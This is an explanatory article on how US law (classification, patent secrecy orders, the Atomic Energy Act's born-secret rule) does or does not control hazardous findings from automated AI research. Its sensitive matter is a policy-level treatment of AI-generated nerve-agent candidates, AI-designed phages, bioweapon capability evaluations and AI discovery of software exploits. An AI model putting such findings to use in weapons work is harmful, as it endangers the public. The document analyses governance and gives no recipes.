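# Controlling disclosure of hazardous inventions discovered by automated AI research

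## What counts as a hazardous finding, and what automated research changes

Disclosure controls on hazardous inventions are the laws, policies and customs that governments and scientists use to try to keep certain research results away from people who would use them for mass harm. In the United States, they include secrecy orders on patent applications, a statute that makes much nuclear information secret no matter who creates it, and reviews of some biology papers before publication. Most of these rules date from a time when every discovery had a human discoverer who knew roughly what they had found and could be ordered to keep it secret. This is less safe to assume when research is automated, meaning that AI systems propose, run or write up the work with little human direction.

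A hazardous finding is a research result whose disclosure would help someone cause serious harm, whether a person or an AI system produced it. It differs from a dangerous material, such as a stock of virus or a drum of toxic chemical, which guards can count, lock up or destroy. A finding is easy to copy, and nobody can take it back from a person who has read it. It also differs from a dangerous model, which is an AI system that could produce hazardous findings. A developer can restrict who uses such a model or train it to refuse, but those measures don't contain findings that already exist. A hazardous finding can also be a patentable invention, meaning something new and useful that an applicant wants to own, but the two categories are different. A prediction that a certain change would make a virus more dangerous is hardly a product, and someone who discovers a patentable poison may never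 file for a patent.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A hazardous finding is a result whose spread carries this risk.

Bostrom divided these hazards by the form the information takes, which affects how well they can be contained. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details, and sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because pointing out the most potent ways to do harm shortens an adversary's search through countless options. Redaction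 works fairly well for data but badly for ideas, which a paper's title can give away, and a public quarrel over a redaction is itself an attention hazard. Bostrom's example of clumsy suppression is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Japan took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, then developed and used them in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda began its bioterror programme in response to American worry about bioterrorism.

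Lewis and colleagues argue that security practice in biology still centres on materials, although information is increasingly the main concern. They see no clear boundary between dangerous and safe information. Even a finding about how a common medicine works could help someone defeat it, and an alarming result may do good if it prompts a defence. They offer rules of thumb instead. A finding is more hazardous the more it adds to what is already widely available, and most hazardous when it solves the hardest remaining problem or substitutes for a resource an attacker lacks. The hazard can grow with time as techniques get cheaper. Uncertainty about the danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

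The hazard also depends on who might misuse the finding. Information that is useless to a lone terrorist can be dangerous if a rogue state has it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues reason, scientists can share easy-to-discover findings widely, because those adversaries probably know them already or soon will. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy finding is risky, because many of them would never have discovered it themselves. Capable AI models complicate this reasoning because they may enable unskilled people to make such discoveries. Secrecy is then less valuable for any finding that a widely available model can reproduce, but remains highly valuable for findings still beyond such models.

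Caution can also do harm, and the best-documented example is probably botulinum toxin H. In 2013 researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work. But withholding the sequence also kept most other groups from working on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, contrary to the original report. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can obstruct both the assessment of a risk and the response to it.

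### What AI systems have already produced

Lewis and colleagues point out that people who could not or would not misuse a hazardous finding can still generate one. The standard example in AI came from a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise for a conference on the misuse of new technology, convened by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company normally used its software to steer candidate drugs away from toxicity, and for the exercise its researchers reversed that goal. The software produced about 40,000 substances in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other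 known chemical weapons and many apparently new compounds, and the model predicted that many would be more toxic than VX. Fabio Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Nobody made any of the substances, and Urbina and his colleagues withheld details.

The exercise established that candidate compounds had become easy to generate, and that the step from a benign search to a dangerous one was small. Whether it proves more than that is debatable. The toxicity values were model predictions, and a compound can't serve as a weapon if no chemist can make it or if it falls apart in air. The list included real chemical weapons, which suggests that the software did better than guessing. But this doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar compounds would work, and no responsible laboratory would run the experiment to find out.

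Researchers have, by contrast, tested AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, but these were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and not people. King, Driscoll and colleagues posted the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* in September 2025, and *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used models that learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text to write complete genomes, with a natural phage as the design template, and then tested the results. Sixteen of the phages were viable. One used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related in evolution to the template's own, so the models had done more than copy the template with small errors.

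Drug Target Review explains that this was hard because genes, regulatory sequences and other elements of a genome interact in complex ways, so a design can look right in every part and still fail as a whole. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, who holds a chair in synthetic genomics at the University of Manchester, called the work an important milestone but noted that these genomes are relatively small. The gap between a small phage and a virus that infects people is large, and the study does not measure it. But the phages did remove one objection to the toxic-compound exercise, that AI designs in the life sciences might exist only on paper.

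System cards for general-purpose models, in which developers describe the tests a model went through before release, are a separate line of evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grades chemical and biological danger at two levels. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of these judgments, a model at the lower level (CB-1) can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. MCNAIR says the higher level (CB-2) concerns novel weapons, and that a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. CB-2 is the level relevant to hazardous findings, because a known weapon is not a new result.

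In June 2026, Anthropic found it much harder to determine whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 than it had been for earlier models. By August, the company had changed the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so judgments made before and after the change may use slightly different standards. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2.

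The most informative numbers come from the November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams with access to the model had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best overall came from a team of phage experts. The model was strong at literature review and computation but poor at judging novelty, as it tended to overrate small variations on existing work.

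These measures are subjective because they rest on graders' estimates and participants' impressions. The teams also had trouble with the software tools around the model, which may have lowered the scores. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have met that threshold, and doubts that such tests will catch the decisive jump in advance. Progress is clearer on a narrower task. In a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June, the company had already reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its models were proposing new hypotheses in life-science research.

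Automated research already yields hazardous findings in software, while in biology and chemistry the public evidence shows only candidates, harmless organisms and help for experts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Every such flaw is a hazardous finding in the full sense, at least until somebody repairs it. AI models also found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

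In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among the users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) stresses that Anthropic intervened although no law required it to.

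Automated research may complicate disclosure rules most by producing hazardous findings that no one notices. A chemist who makes a new poison generally knows it, but when a system returns 40,000 candidates overnight, most go unread. A developer that relies on the model to flag the dangerous ones is relying on its sense of what is new and what matters, which was weak according to the November card. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to anticipate the hazard before the work begins. That is sound advice for a project with a proposal, a budget and a year of bench work ahead, but it is harder to follow when the result comes one night after the idea.

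### Why ordinary classification misses private findings

The US government usually cannot classify such a result. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules for classified information, allows classification only when four conditions hold. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own the information, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of the order's categories. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

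A private laboratory's list of new nerve agents falls outside the order only because the government does not own, produce or control it. The list fits the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The damage from disclosure would also be easy to describe. But the order defines "information" as information that the government owns, produces or controls, so its other provisions do not cover the list either. Even an official who was certain that publication would lead to deaths would have no power under the order to forbid it.

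The rules differ somewhat for publicly funded work. A contractor or grantee who originates information that he or she believes requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide. This duty depends on a person's belief, so a result that an AI agent has written to a file and no grantee has read does not trigger it. The agency must still satisfy the ownership-or-control condition, which for a university result probably depends on the terms of the grant. Officials must also leave basic research unclassified unless it clearly relates to national security, and must not classify any information if they have significant doubt about the need. These limits reflect an older policy, which Lewis and colleagues quote from a 1985 directive by President Reagan, that the products of fundamental research should remain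 unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

Nuclear information is the major exception. US law treats one category of it, called Restricted Data, as secret no matter who creates it. The Obama administration's order leaves that category to the Atomic Energy Act and has no general counterpart for chemistry or biology.

### Three test findings

Three imagined findings provide a common test for the rules that do exist.

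In Case A, a private company's AI system lists new toxic compounds. The company has no government contract and files no patent application. This is close to what happened in 2022, except that nothing guarantees the company will act responsibly. Ordinary classification does not apply, and the executive order does not stop the company from keeping, deleting, selling or posting the list. In Bostrom's terms, the list is mainly a data hazard. Keeping it private would remove most of the danger, although the idea that such lists are easy to make has been public for years.

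In Case B, an AI agent at a publicly funded university predicts a change that would help a virus evade immunity, and the researchers want to publish the finding. Here the idea itself does more of the harm, since a summary might tell a skilled reader most of what matters. The finding is also dual-use, because people who design vaccines or watch for new strains would want it. The grantee has a duty to notify an agency, but that duty falls on researchers who believe their result requires classification, and these researchers believe theirs belongs in a journal. They also have incentives to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that funders increasingly require scientists to put data in the public domain, and that universities seldom award tenure for papers that researchers withheld.

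In Case C, an unknown user abroad gets the same result as the university in Case B, but from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. There is no grant, no journal and no developer with a log of the conversation, and US officials would not know whom to order to keep quiet. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so Case C could follow Case B fairly soon, or come before it if the university was slow. Case C also changes the right decision in Case B. If the user abroad means harm, withholding the university's paper denies vaccine designers a prediction the attacker already has. The officials or editors weighing that paper cannot find out whether Case C has already happened.

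## Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 partly fills a gap left by ordinary classification. It lets the US government forbid a private inventor to disclose an invention that the government neither owns nor paid for, but only after someone applies for a patent on it.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for describing the invention fully enough that a skilled person could make and use it. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing. If the invention is a weapon, the description is hazardous because others could use it to make the weapon.

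Congress first let the patent office keep inventions secret in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped that condition in 1940. It passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the temporary rules and expose the inventions they covered, as Nestor recounts in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). The House Committee on Government Operations later investigated the system and found, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), that nobody had ever set down a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime.

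### From application to order

The patent office screens every application for security, including the provisional applications that inventors file early to secure a filing date. Screeners look for subjects on a list of sensitive technologies and refer possible matches to the defence agencies. Two unions stated in a 2025 lawsuit over bargaining rights that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*).

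Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates the referred applications to the armed services and defence agencies through a web-based system, then sends the department's recommendation to the patent office. DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* also lists the Department of Energy as a reviewer, along with any other agency the president designates as a defence agency.

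The legal test depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the agency holding that interest can obtain an order when disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. If it does not, an agency must conclude that disclosure "would" be detrimental. An order on a purely private invention is called a John Doe order. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even the stricter test is easier to meet than the one for classification, which requires "damage" to national security, and that the government has not publicly defined "detrimental".

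The Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order once an agency asks for one. The House Committee on Government Operations said that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office can do little more than point out that the invention is already in print.

There are three types of order, which the patent office (USPTO) describes in USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025):

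- Type 1 blocks disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export, but otherwise allows wide use of the technical information and permits patent filings in certain countries.
- Type 2 applies to inventions that contain classified information, and people must handle the application like any other classified document.
- Type 3, the general secrecy order, covers everything else, including orders that agencies outside the Defense Department request. It forbids any disclosure without permission.

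Type 1 orders suit inventions such as a radar component that a company may sell at home but not to a rival army. They are a poor fit for hazardous findings because the person who misuses a poison or a virus may well live in the United States. Type 1 was still the most common type in fiscal 2024, with 145 of 356 new orders.

### Living under an order

An order lasts one year, and the Commissioner renews it for another year whenever the sponsoring agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The statute sets no limit on renewals. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency continue without yearly review until some months after the war or emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and its effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979.

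While the order stands, the patent office examines the application but will neither publish it nor grant a patent. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, which forfeits any claim for compensation. The patent office told Congress in 1980 that an order attaches to the subject matter and stays in force after the application ends, so withdrawing the application does not lift the order.

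An inventor can petition to have the order lifted or changed, but the patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides it. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. More than 6,000 orders are in force, but USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. Petitions may be rare because inventors are resigned to the orders, or because most orders fall on government agencies and contractors, who are used to secrecy.

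The Act also entitles inventors to compensation for the harm the order does and for any government use of the invention. The right begins only when the patent office finds the application otherwise fit for a patent. The agency that wanted the order decides what amount is fair. If the inventor doesn't accept a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of that amount, and the inventor can sue for more.

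The last element is the foreign filing licence. Without one, a person who makes an invention in the United States may not apply for a patent on it abroad until six months after filing in the US. The patent office treats each US application as a request for a licence and usually answers on the filing receipt. An inventor who files abroad too early without a licence can lose the US patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

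### How many orders there are

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025, including 18 new John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) reports 102 new orders and 30 rescissions in fiscal 2025. It is a weak source, a web article with figures later than its stated date, but those numbers account exactly for the increase.

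| Fiscal year | New orders | John Doe orders among them | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 132 | 39 | 5,784 |
| 2018 | 85 | 43 | 5,792 |
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 6,543 |

Published figures for new orders differ mostly because they cover different years. The Federation of American Scientists counted 143 in fiscal 2011 and 121 in fiscal 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), while the unions' 2025 court filing put the number at about 50 a year. That is a fair figure for 2020 and 2021, but it was out of date by the time of the filing. The unions also had a reason to prefer a low number, since they were arguing that national security is a minor part of the patent office's work.

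Secrecy orders affect a tiny share of patent applications in any year. The patent office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Squires, 2026, in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). There was roughly one new secrecy order for every 4,700 applications (102 orders, or 0.02%) and one John Doe order for every 26,000. These ratios are approximate because some orders cover applications from the year before.

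John Doe orders, which are imposed on private inventors, are the secrecy orders that matter for private AI research, and their number does not follow the total. Private inventors received 53 orders in fiscal 2007 (Federation of American Scientists, 2007) but none in 2024, when new orders of all kinds nearly tripled to 356. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of those. The increase therefore shows that the armed services kept more of their own and their contractors' inventions secret, and is not evidence that officials found more hazards in private laboratories.

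### What the screeners look for

The current screening list is secret. Officials released the 1971 edition after a freedom of information request, and Nestor reports that it includes chemical warfare agents, along with inflatable boats, solar generators and noise devices for psychological warfare. Only broad headings are left unredacted in the released 2009 edition, but they match those of 1971. A 1991 description of the programme on the Federation of American Scientists website lists only five pages of revisions to the 1971 edition, the last in 1984.

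The list therefore probably still covers chemical weapons. Whether it covers biology is less clear, because the 1971 edition is older than genetic engineering and nothing public shows whether later editions mention changes to a virus. Defence, intelligence, energy and space agencies sponsored the new orders between 2020 and 2024, and no health agency did. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* reports that cryptography and communications for guiding weapons tend to attract orders, and that the oldest surviving orders date from the early 1940s and almost certainly concern nuclear technology.

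An alert examiner could refer an application on a subject missing from the short list, because the legal test is national security in general. But examiners have two minutes per application, so what they notice probably depends heavily on what is on the list. They would notice an application for a new nerve agent but might miss one that describes a change in a viral protein as a vaccine target.

### Inventors in court

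The leading case is *Halpern v. United States* (1958), in which an inventor sought compensation and the government objected that a trial would expose military secrets. The federal appeals court in New York held that a judge could try such a claim behind closed doors if this was possible "without running any serious risk of divulgence of military secrets". It reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage inventors to bring militarily useful ideas to the government, and that few would do so if they could not obtain the promised compensation.

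*Halpern* preserved the right to compensation, but few inventors have gained much from it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled eight, three before litigation and five during it. The two largest settlements the committee described went to big companies, International Telephone and Telegraph ($1 million in 1961, plus licence fees) and General Electric ($400,000 in 1977, plus a licence payment). Both involved radar inventions that the government had used. An inventor has a much weaker case if the government only suppresses the invention. The defence agencies argued that a secrecy order cost the inventor nothing if the government was the only potential buyer and chose not to buy.

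Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and received a secrecy order. They sued the Air Force in 2014, after the order had ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records a settlement of $63,000 in December 2015, a typical amount for such claims. They also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech, but the court refused to consider this because the order was no longer in force. Nestor calls this a Catch-22, because the inventor can hardly discuss an order while it lasts and the government can plead state secrets, but the inventor loses standing to challenge the order once it ends. So the courts have never settled whether a John Doe order is a lawful prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place.

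### Other countries

Section 22 of the UK Patents Act provides a similar power, but the UK's Intellectual Property Office lists technologies that may be "prejudicial to national security or public safety". The public safety ground fits hazardous findings better than the American test, since a toxic compound can endanger the public without being of military interest. The UK also released its 2008 screening list with few redactions, and Nestor argues that this makes the heavy redaction of the American list hard to justify.

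China's Patent Law requires anyone who completed an invention in China to pass a confidentiality examination before applying for a patent abroad, and denies a Chinese patent on the invention to anyone who skips it. As in the United States, the examination begins when someone seeks a patent.

The 1960 NATO agreement on secret inventions, designed to help allies share military technology, links the national systems. An inventor under a secrecy order in one member country can file in another, which then imposes matching secrecy. The agreement covers only inventions that a member state has already placed under secrecy. Few such applications seem to reach the United States, where the patent office recorded nine new orders of foreign origin in fiscal 2024 and none in the previous four years.

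### Case A: the company that does not file

The company in Case A has not filed a patent application for its toxic compounds, so nobody screens the list and no agency can ask for a secrecy order. The company also has little reason to file, because most poisons have no lawful market.

The company can instead keep its list of toxic molecules as a trade secret. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* gives three requirements: the information must have actual or potential economic value, others must not know it or be able to find it out easily, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The list might not have enough economic value to qualify, although the bar is low and the company could argue that knowing which molecules are toxic helps it design safe drugs.

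Trade secrecy would keep the list out of public view, and the company could sue an employee who took it. For a careful company, this may work as well as a secrecy order. But trade secret law lets the company choose whether to keep the list secret. The company can sell the list, store it carelessly or publish it, and the government may never learn that it exists. The protection is also weakest for the findings that are easiest to repeat. Sprankling expects courts to start using what AI systems can find out as the standard for whether information is easy to discover. A result that a public model would give to anyone with a similar prompt may then not count as a trade secret.

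A worried company might file a patent application in the hope of receiving a secrecy order. One inventor, who had applied for a patent on a cheap way to separate uranium isotopes, asked for an order and sued when the Defense and Energy Departments refused. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), the court found the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. His case was unusual in that he also wanted $500 million, and the agencies may simply have thought that the process would not work. Still, Nestor concludes from it that an inventor's belief in the danger does not predict whether the government will issue an order. If a company files and is refused an order, its list is due to be published unless it withdraws the application in time.

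### When no human conceived the invention

Automated research gives companies another reason not to file patent applications, because they may be unable to patent an invention that no person conceived. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law, rejecting Stephen Thaler's attempt to name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of two products. In November 2025 the patent office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under the new guidance, the office treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment, and considers whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing.

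The requirement that a person conceive the invention is probably easy to meet in most drug projects, since a chemist who steers the search and settles on a particular molecule has a good claim to have conceived it. It is much harder to meet for a list of 40,000 candidates that nobody has read, because no one can truthfully claim to have invented a candidate they have no definite idea of. Sprankling concludes that an invention made with little or no human involvement falls into the public domain unless its owner can keep it as a trade secret. More automated research therefore gives owners a stronger reason to choose trade secrecy over applying to the patent office, which is the only office that screens private findings for danger.

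If the company files anyway, the government could probably still impose a secrecy order, because the statute refers to an application that discloses an invention, and agencies can review it before an examiner has decided who the inventor was. But the company gains a right to compensation only when the application is otherwise fit for a patent, and an application without a human inventor never will be. The company could therefore be silenced indefinitely without compensation. No court seems to have considered this question, but a lawyer who saw the risk would advise against filing.

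Congress could remove this obstacle by allowing secrecy orders on AI-made inventions without granting them patents. That would help only if companies had a reason to submit them other than getting a patent.

### Case B: the university that wants to publish

The Act gives the government slightly more control over the university in Case B, because public money paid for its prediction about immune evasion. *The Invention Secrecy Act* (Locke, 2019) explains that researchers with federal funding must report inventions to the funding agency before they file for a patent, so in theory an agency learns of the finding before the patent office does. But the duty covers inventions, and a prediction alone may not count as one.

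If the university files a patent application, perhaps for a vaccine based on the prediction, the government may have a property interest in the invention. The agency that holds such an interest is the one entitled to request a secrecy order, and here that would be a funder of health or science research. Its staff may understand viruses better than the Navy's do, but they have little practice with secrecy orders. It is unclear whether funding alone creates a property interest. The House Committee on Government Operations noted in 1980 that this question had gone unanswered for 29 years.

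The simplest way to avoid a secrecy order is to publish first. Publishing a paper requires no permission from the patent office, and an order on something already in print is pointless. In 1979, a year after disputed orders on cryptography, the director of the National Security Agency said that if the inventor had published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". An inventor who publishes first can still get an American patent, because US law allows filing up to a year after disclosure. According to Nestor, the America Invents Act widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures in 2013, notably for disclosures abroad, which made secrecy orders less effective.

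Locke notes that most other countries refuse a patent on anything already public, so inventors who want worldwide rights usually file before they publish. As a result, many university inventions reach the security screeners before publication. But filing does not bar researchers from publishing. They may post their paper until a secrecy order arrives, and in early 1980 applications waited 40 to 60 working days to reach the security screen. Even if the wait is much shorter now, researchers can post a preprint the same afternoon they file.

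In *Dangerous Minds*, Vanzant considers extending the Act's approach to scientific papers through a statute that would require biologists to submit their work to a board that could issue secrecy orders of limited length. He likes that this would add legal force to voluntary review, but recognizes that the patent model does not transfer easily. Applying for a patent is voluntary, so the government can attach conditions to the benefit it offers. It gives no comparable benefit to scientists who publish in private journals, so it may not have similar leverage over them.

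### Whether the foreign filing licence widens the Act's reach

A defender of the Act might reply that it already extends beyond people who want American patents. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence before filing first abroad, whatever their citizenship. USPTO can then send the invention for security review even though no US application exists. It expects 6,948 requests a year for quick licences with no corresponding US application.

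The reply is right about inventors who seek patents abroad. The licence closes an obvious loophole, and the threat of losing American patent rights gives companies a strong reason to comply. But the rule applies only to patent filings and their equivalents for designs and models, so it does not cover posting a list of compounds on a foreign website or emailing it to a colleague overseas. Export-control law, a separate system, may forbid some of those transfers. The licence does not change Case A, since a company that wants no patent at home rarely wants one abroad.

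Whether an inventor needs a US licence to file abroad also depends on where the invention was made. Locke notes that courts have already had to consider this question for human inventors. The location could be much harder to establish when the research is automated. A scientist in Boston might set the goal while a model on servers in Ireland does the search and a colleague in Singapore reads the results. If the legal test is where a human conceived the invention, the answer may be Singapore, in which case no US licence is needed.

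### Case C: the unknown user abroad

In Case C, someone in another country gets the university's result from an open-weight model. The invention was not made in the United States, so the licence rule does not apply. A user who means harm will not apply for a patent anywhere. If the user were an honest researcher who filed in a NATO country, that government might impose secrecy and the United States could match it, but only if an official there saw the danger.

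An order on the university's application in Case B would not bind this user either. The criminal penalty in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* applies to people who disclose an invention "with knowledge of such order", and someone who found the invention independently has no such knowledge. If the user posts the result online, the university still may not disclose it until the agency that requested the order tells the Commissioner that secrecy is no longer necessary.

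## The born-secret rule for nuclear information

Secrecy orders do not cover the company in Case A because it never applies for a patent, but US nuclear law does not depend on an application. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official knows it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

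### What the law makes secret

The 1946 Act created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses on the *About the blog* page of the blog Restricted Data that Congress did not limit the category to data created by the government or data that an official considers dangerous. In 1954, Congress added the design of weapons to the definition and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium.

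Congress had considered a narrower category. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US system, says that a December 1945 draft left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told the senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the final version controlled both. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a committee was working on the bill. Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

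Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and government ownership or control. A secrecy order requires a patent application and a request from an agency. On a literal reading of the Act, Restricted Data requires none of these. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the hypothetical example of a private citizen who scribbles their own weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim a right to seize. Restricted Data status also has no expiry date, whereas secrecy orders normally need yearly renewal.

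The Act forbids people to pass Restricted Data to anyone who has no authority to receive it, but it doesn't forbid them to discover it. Disclosure is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to benefit a foreign nation. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to disclose the data. Quist points out the odd result that people without a security clearance could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it.

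Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), quoted in Harris's *How nuclear information has been hidden* (2021), says only that the statute is "open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret. The Energy Department now administers the category, and its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) soften that interpretation by giving officials a role in deciding what is secret. Officials presume that new information fitting the definition is secret until the department's classification director rules on it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information from a private source. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. The department adopted this procedure in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private information at all.

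The director also must not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need to. Quist doubts that the Act allows this much discretion, because on a strict reading officials can release Restricted Data but cannot decide what enters the category.

### Release, patents and the duty to report

Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not harm the country's defence and security. Congress relaxed this test in 1954 because it wanted private industry to build nuclear power stations. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, allows publication that poses no "undue risk" and requires continuous review. The Energy Department's criteria include whether the information would help terrorists or hostile states, whether it would benefit public debate or economic growth, and whether it is already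 so well known that keeping it secret would damage the classification system's credibility.

Releases are hard to reverse. Quist reports that some data released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. Officials had understood the Act to bar them from making released data secret again. In 1981, Congress gave the Energy Department limited control over some of the released data. Leaked data, however, remains secret by law. People with access must not comment on leaked material, because a comment could confirm that it is accurate.

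The Act also treats inventors differently than the Invention Secrecy Act does. The U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, and it revoked existing patents on them with compensation. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either report it to the government or describe it in a patent application within 180 days.

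The reporting duty is more relevant to private AI research than the bar on patents, because it applies to inventors who would prefer to stay silent. If the company in Case A had found a new way to enrich uranium, it could not lawfully have kept the method as a trade secret without reporting it. But the 180 days begin when a person discovers, or has reason to believe, that the invention is useful for such a purpose, so output that nobody has read probably does not start the 180-day period.

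### Private discoverers

Officials have usually got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then administered the Act, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and all four complied, according to Quist.

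A longer dispute concerned laser fusion, a proposed energy source in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded from computer simulations in the late 1960s that it might work. He took the idea to the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel, who founded KMS Fusion to pursue it. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a talk by Wellerstein, recounts that in October 1969 officials ordered the two men to stop because the idea was too close to the secret design of the hydrogen bomb and they thought Brueckner was profiting from knowledge he had gained as a contractor. They later threatened him with jail.

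Brueckner gave a milder account in Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), recalling that the commission had been strict but fair and had let the company proceed with a delay of only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

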